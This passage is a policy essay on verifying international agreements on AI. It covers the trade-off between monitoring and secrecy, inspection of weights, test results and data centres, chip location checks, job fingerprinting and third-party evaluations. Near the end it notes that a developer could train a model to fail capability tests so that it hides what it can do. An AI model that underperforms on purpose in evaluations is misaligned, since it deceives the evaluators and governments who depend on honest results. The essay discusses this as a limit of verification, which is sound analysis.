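Governments might accept that more openness would make everyone safer and still refuse it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often save money by agreeing to stop. They seldom agree, because an agreement needs monitoring, and monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. If reassuring the other side takes more information than a state can safely give, no agreement is possible, even if both governments want one.

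Iraq is one of their cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors looked for banned weapons there, and in 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Iraq therefore had reason to fear that inspections would expose its leaders and defences, whatever else it was hiding.

For AI the trade-off differs between the things an inspector might want to see.

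| What a rival inspects | What it could confirm | What it could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Which model a company has, and what it can do without safeguards | The model itself, which anyone with enough chips could then run |
| Test results | Which dangerous tasks the model has carried out | Flaws to exploit, gaps in safeguards, and test questions that are no longer secret |
| Computing sites | How many chips a country has and roughly how hard they work | The location of power lines, cooling and guards |

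Weights are the extreme case, because an inspector could carry away a copy of a model on a small disk, which he couldn't do with a missile. Test results are easier to share in summary, as OpenAI did with Astra, but a summary leaves out what the other side most wants to know.

In their theory of MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to be able to disrupt each other's data centres to deter a bid for dominance, and they suggest building the sites far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But Coe and Vaynman's trade-off implies that this same vulnerability will make governments hide their sites and keep inspectors out. A state that took MAIM seriously would have good reason to bury its chips or spread them over many buildings, and its rivals would then be more afraid because they would know less about what it had.

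Civilian use of data centers makes inspection even harder. The same chips may run models for customers at some times and train a new model at others, so an inspector looking for one kind of work would see the private data of thousands of firms. Shoker and colleagues also caution that hardware controls are not enough, because better algorithms and openly available models let people do more with the chips they have.

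### Checking a claim without seeing everything

Researchers have looked for ways to let a state prove one fact and keep the rest secret. The most thorough survey is probably *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They conclude that states could eventually check each other's large AI projects in six largely independent ways. These rely on security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and measures involving people, such as whistleblower protection. A state trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. They also warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attempt to defeat them.

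Location checks are among the simplest measures. A server at a known place sends a coded question, and the chip uses a secret key to reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometres away. Delaying the reply could make the chip seem further away, but it couldn't seem nearer unless someone had extracted the key. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. The method would help to show that a declared chip is where its owner says it is, but it wouldn't show what the chip is doing or reveal chips that never reply.

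A more ambitious measure would check the computing jobs themselves. A device on the data centre's network would record coded fingerprints of each job. Inspectors would pick some jobs at random, and the owner would have to run them again in a sealed facility that both sides had examined. If the results matched the fingerprints, the owner had described those jobs truthfully. No weights would need to leave the building. If 1% of jobs were falsely described, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Engineers would first have to build recorders that neither side could tamper with or use for spying, and no two rival states have yet tried such a system.

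A fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code computed from a file, can also protect model weights. In practice, any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can rebuild the file from the code. A company could give a foreign government the hash of the model it had tested. An inspector with access to a working system could later confirm that it was running the same model. This would address doubts about whether officers had brought their real decision-support system to a joint test, but it would not rule out the company having a better model on another server.

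Tests by trusted third parties are the closest to practical use. In METR's pilot of February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Readers therefore received a judgement on secret material and a statement about what was missing. The arrangement is realistic, since four competitors accepted it.

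A tester working between rival states would need both governments' trust. For example, a neutral country could provide a sealed building, and American and Chinese experts could each bring 50 secret tasks. The developer would run its model on all of them and report outside the building only whether the model passed an agreed threshold. Neither side would take away the weights, the tasks or the model's answers.

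Such a test would work well for proving that a model can do something. It can't prove to states that fear a hidden lead that a rival lacks a capability, because the developer could bring a weaker model or train a strong one to fail. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a group that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that even honest tests may not predict much. Evidence that a state has no better model elsewhere would have to come from counting its chips and accounting for how they are used, and the methods for doing that aren't ready.

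Governments can already find the largest data centres through satellite images and building permits, and analysts can estimate their capacity from the cooling equipment on the roof. Developers could now start publishing, on a fixed timetable, their decisions on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and how long after the first evidence they made each decision. A government could also name an official to answer a rival's questions about such an announcement, which is close to Shoker and colleagues' suggestion that states name whoever approves a worrying capability. When OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, a foreign ministry that wanted details had no one obvious to ask except the company.
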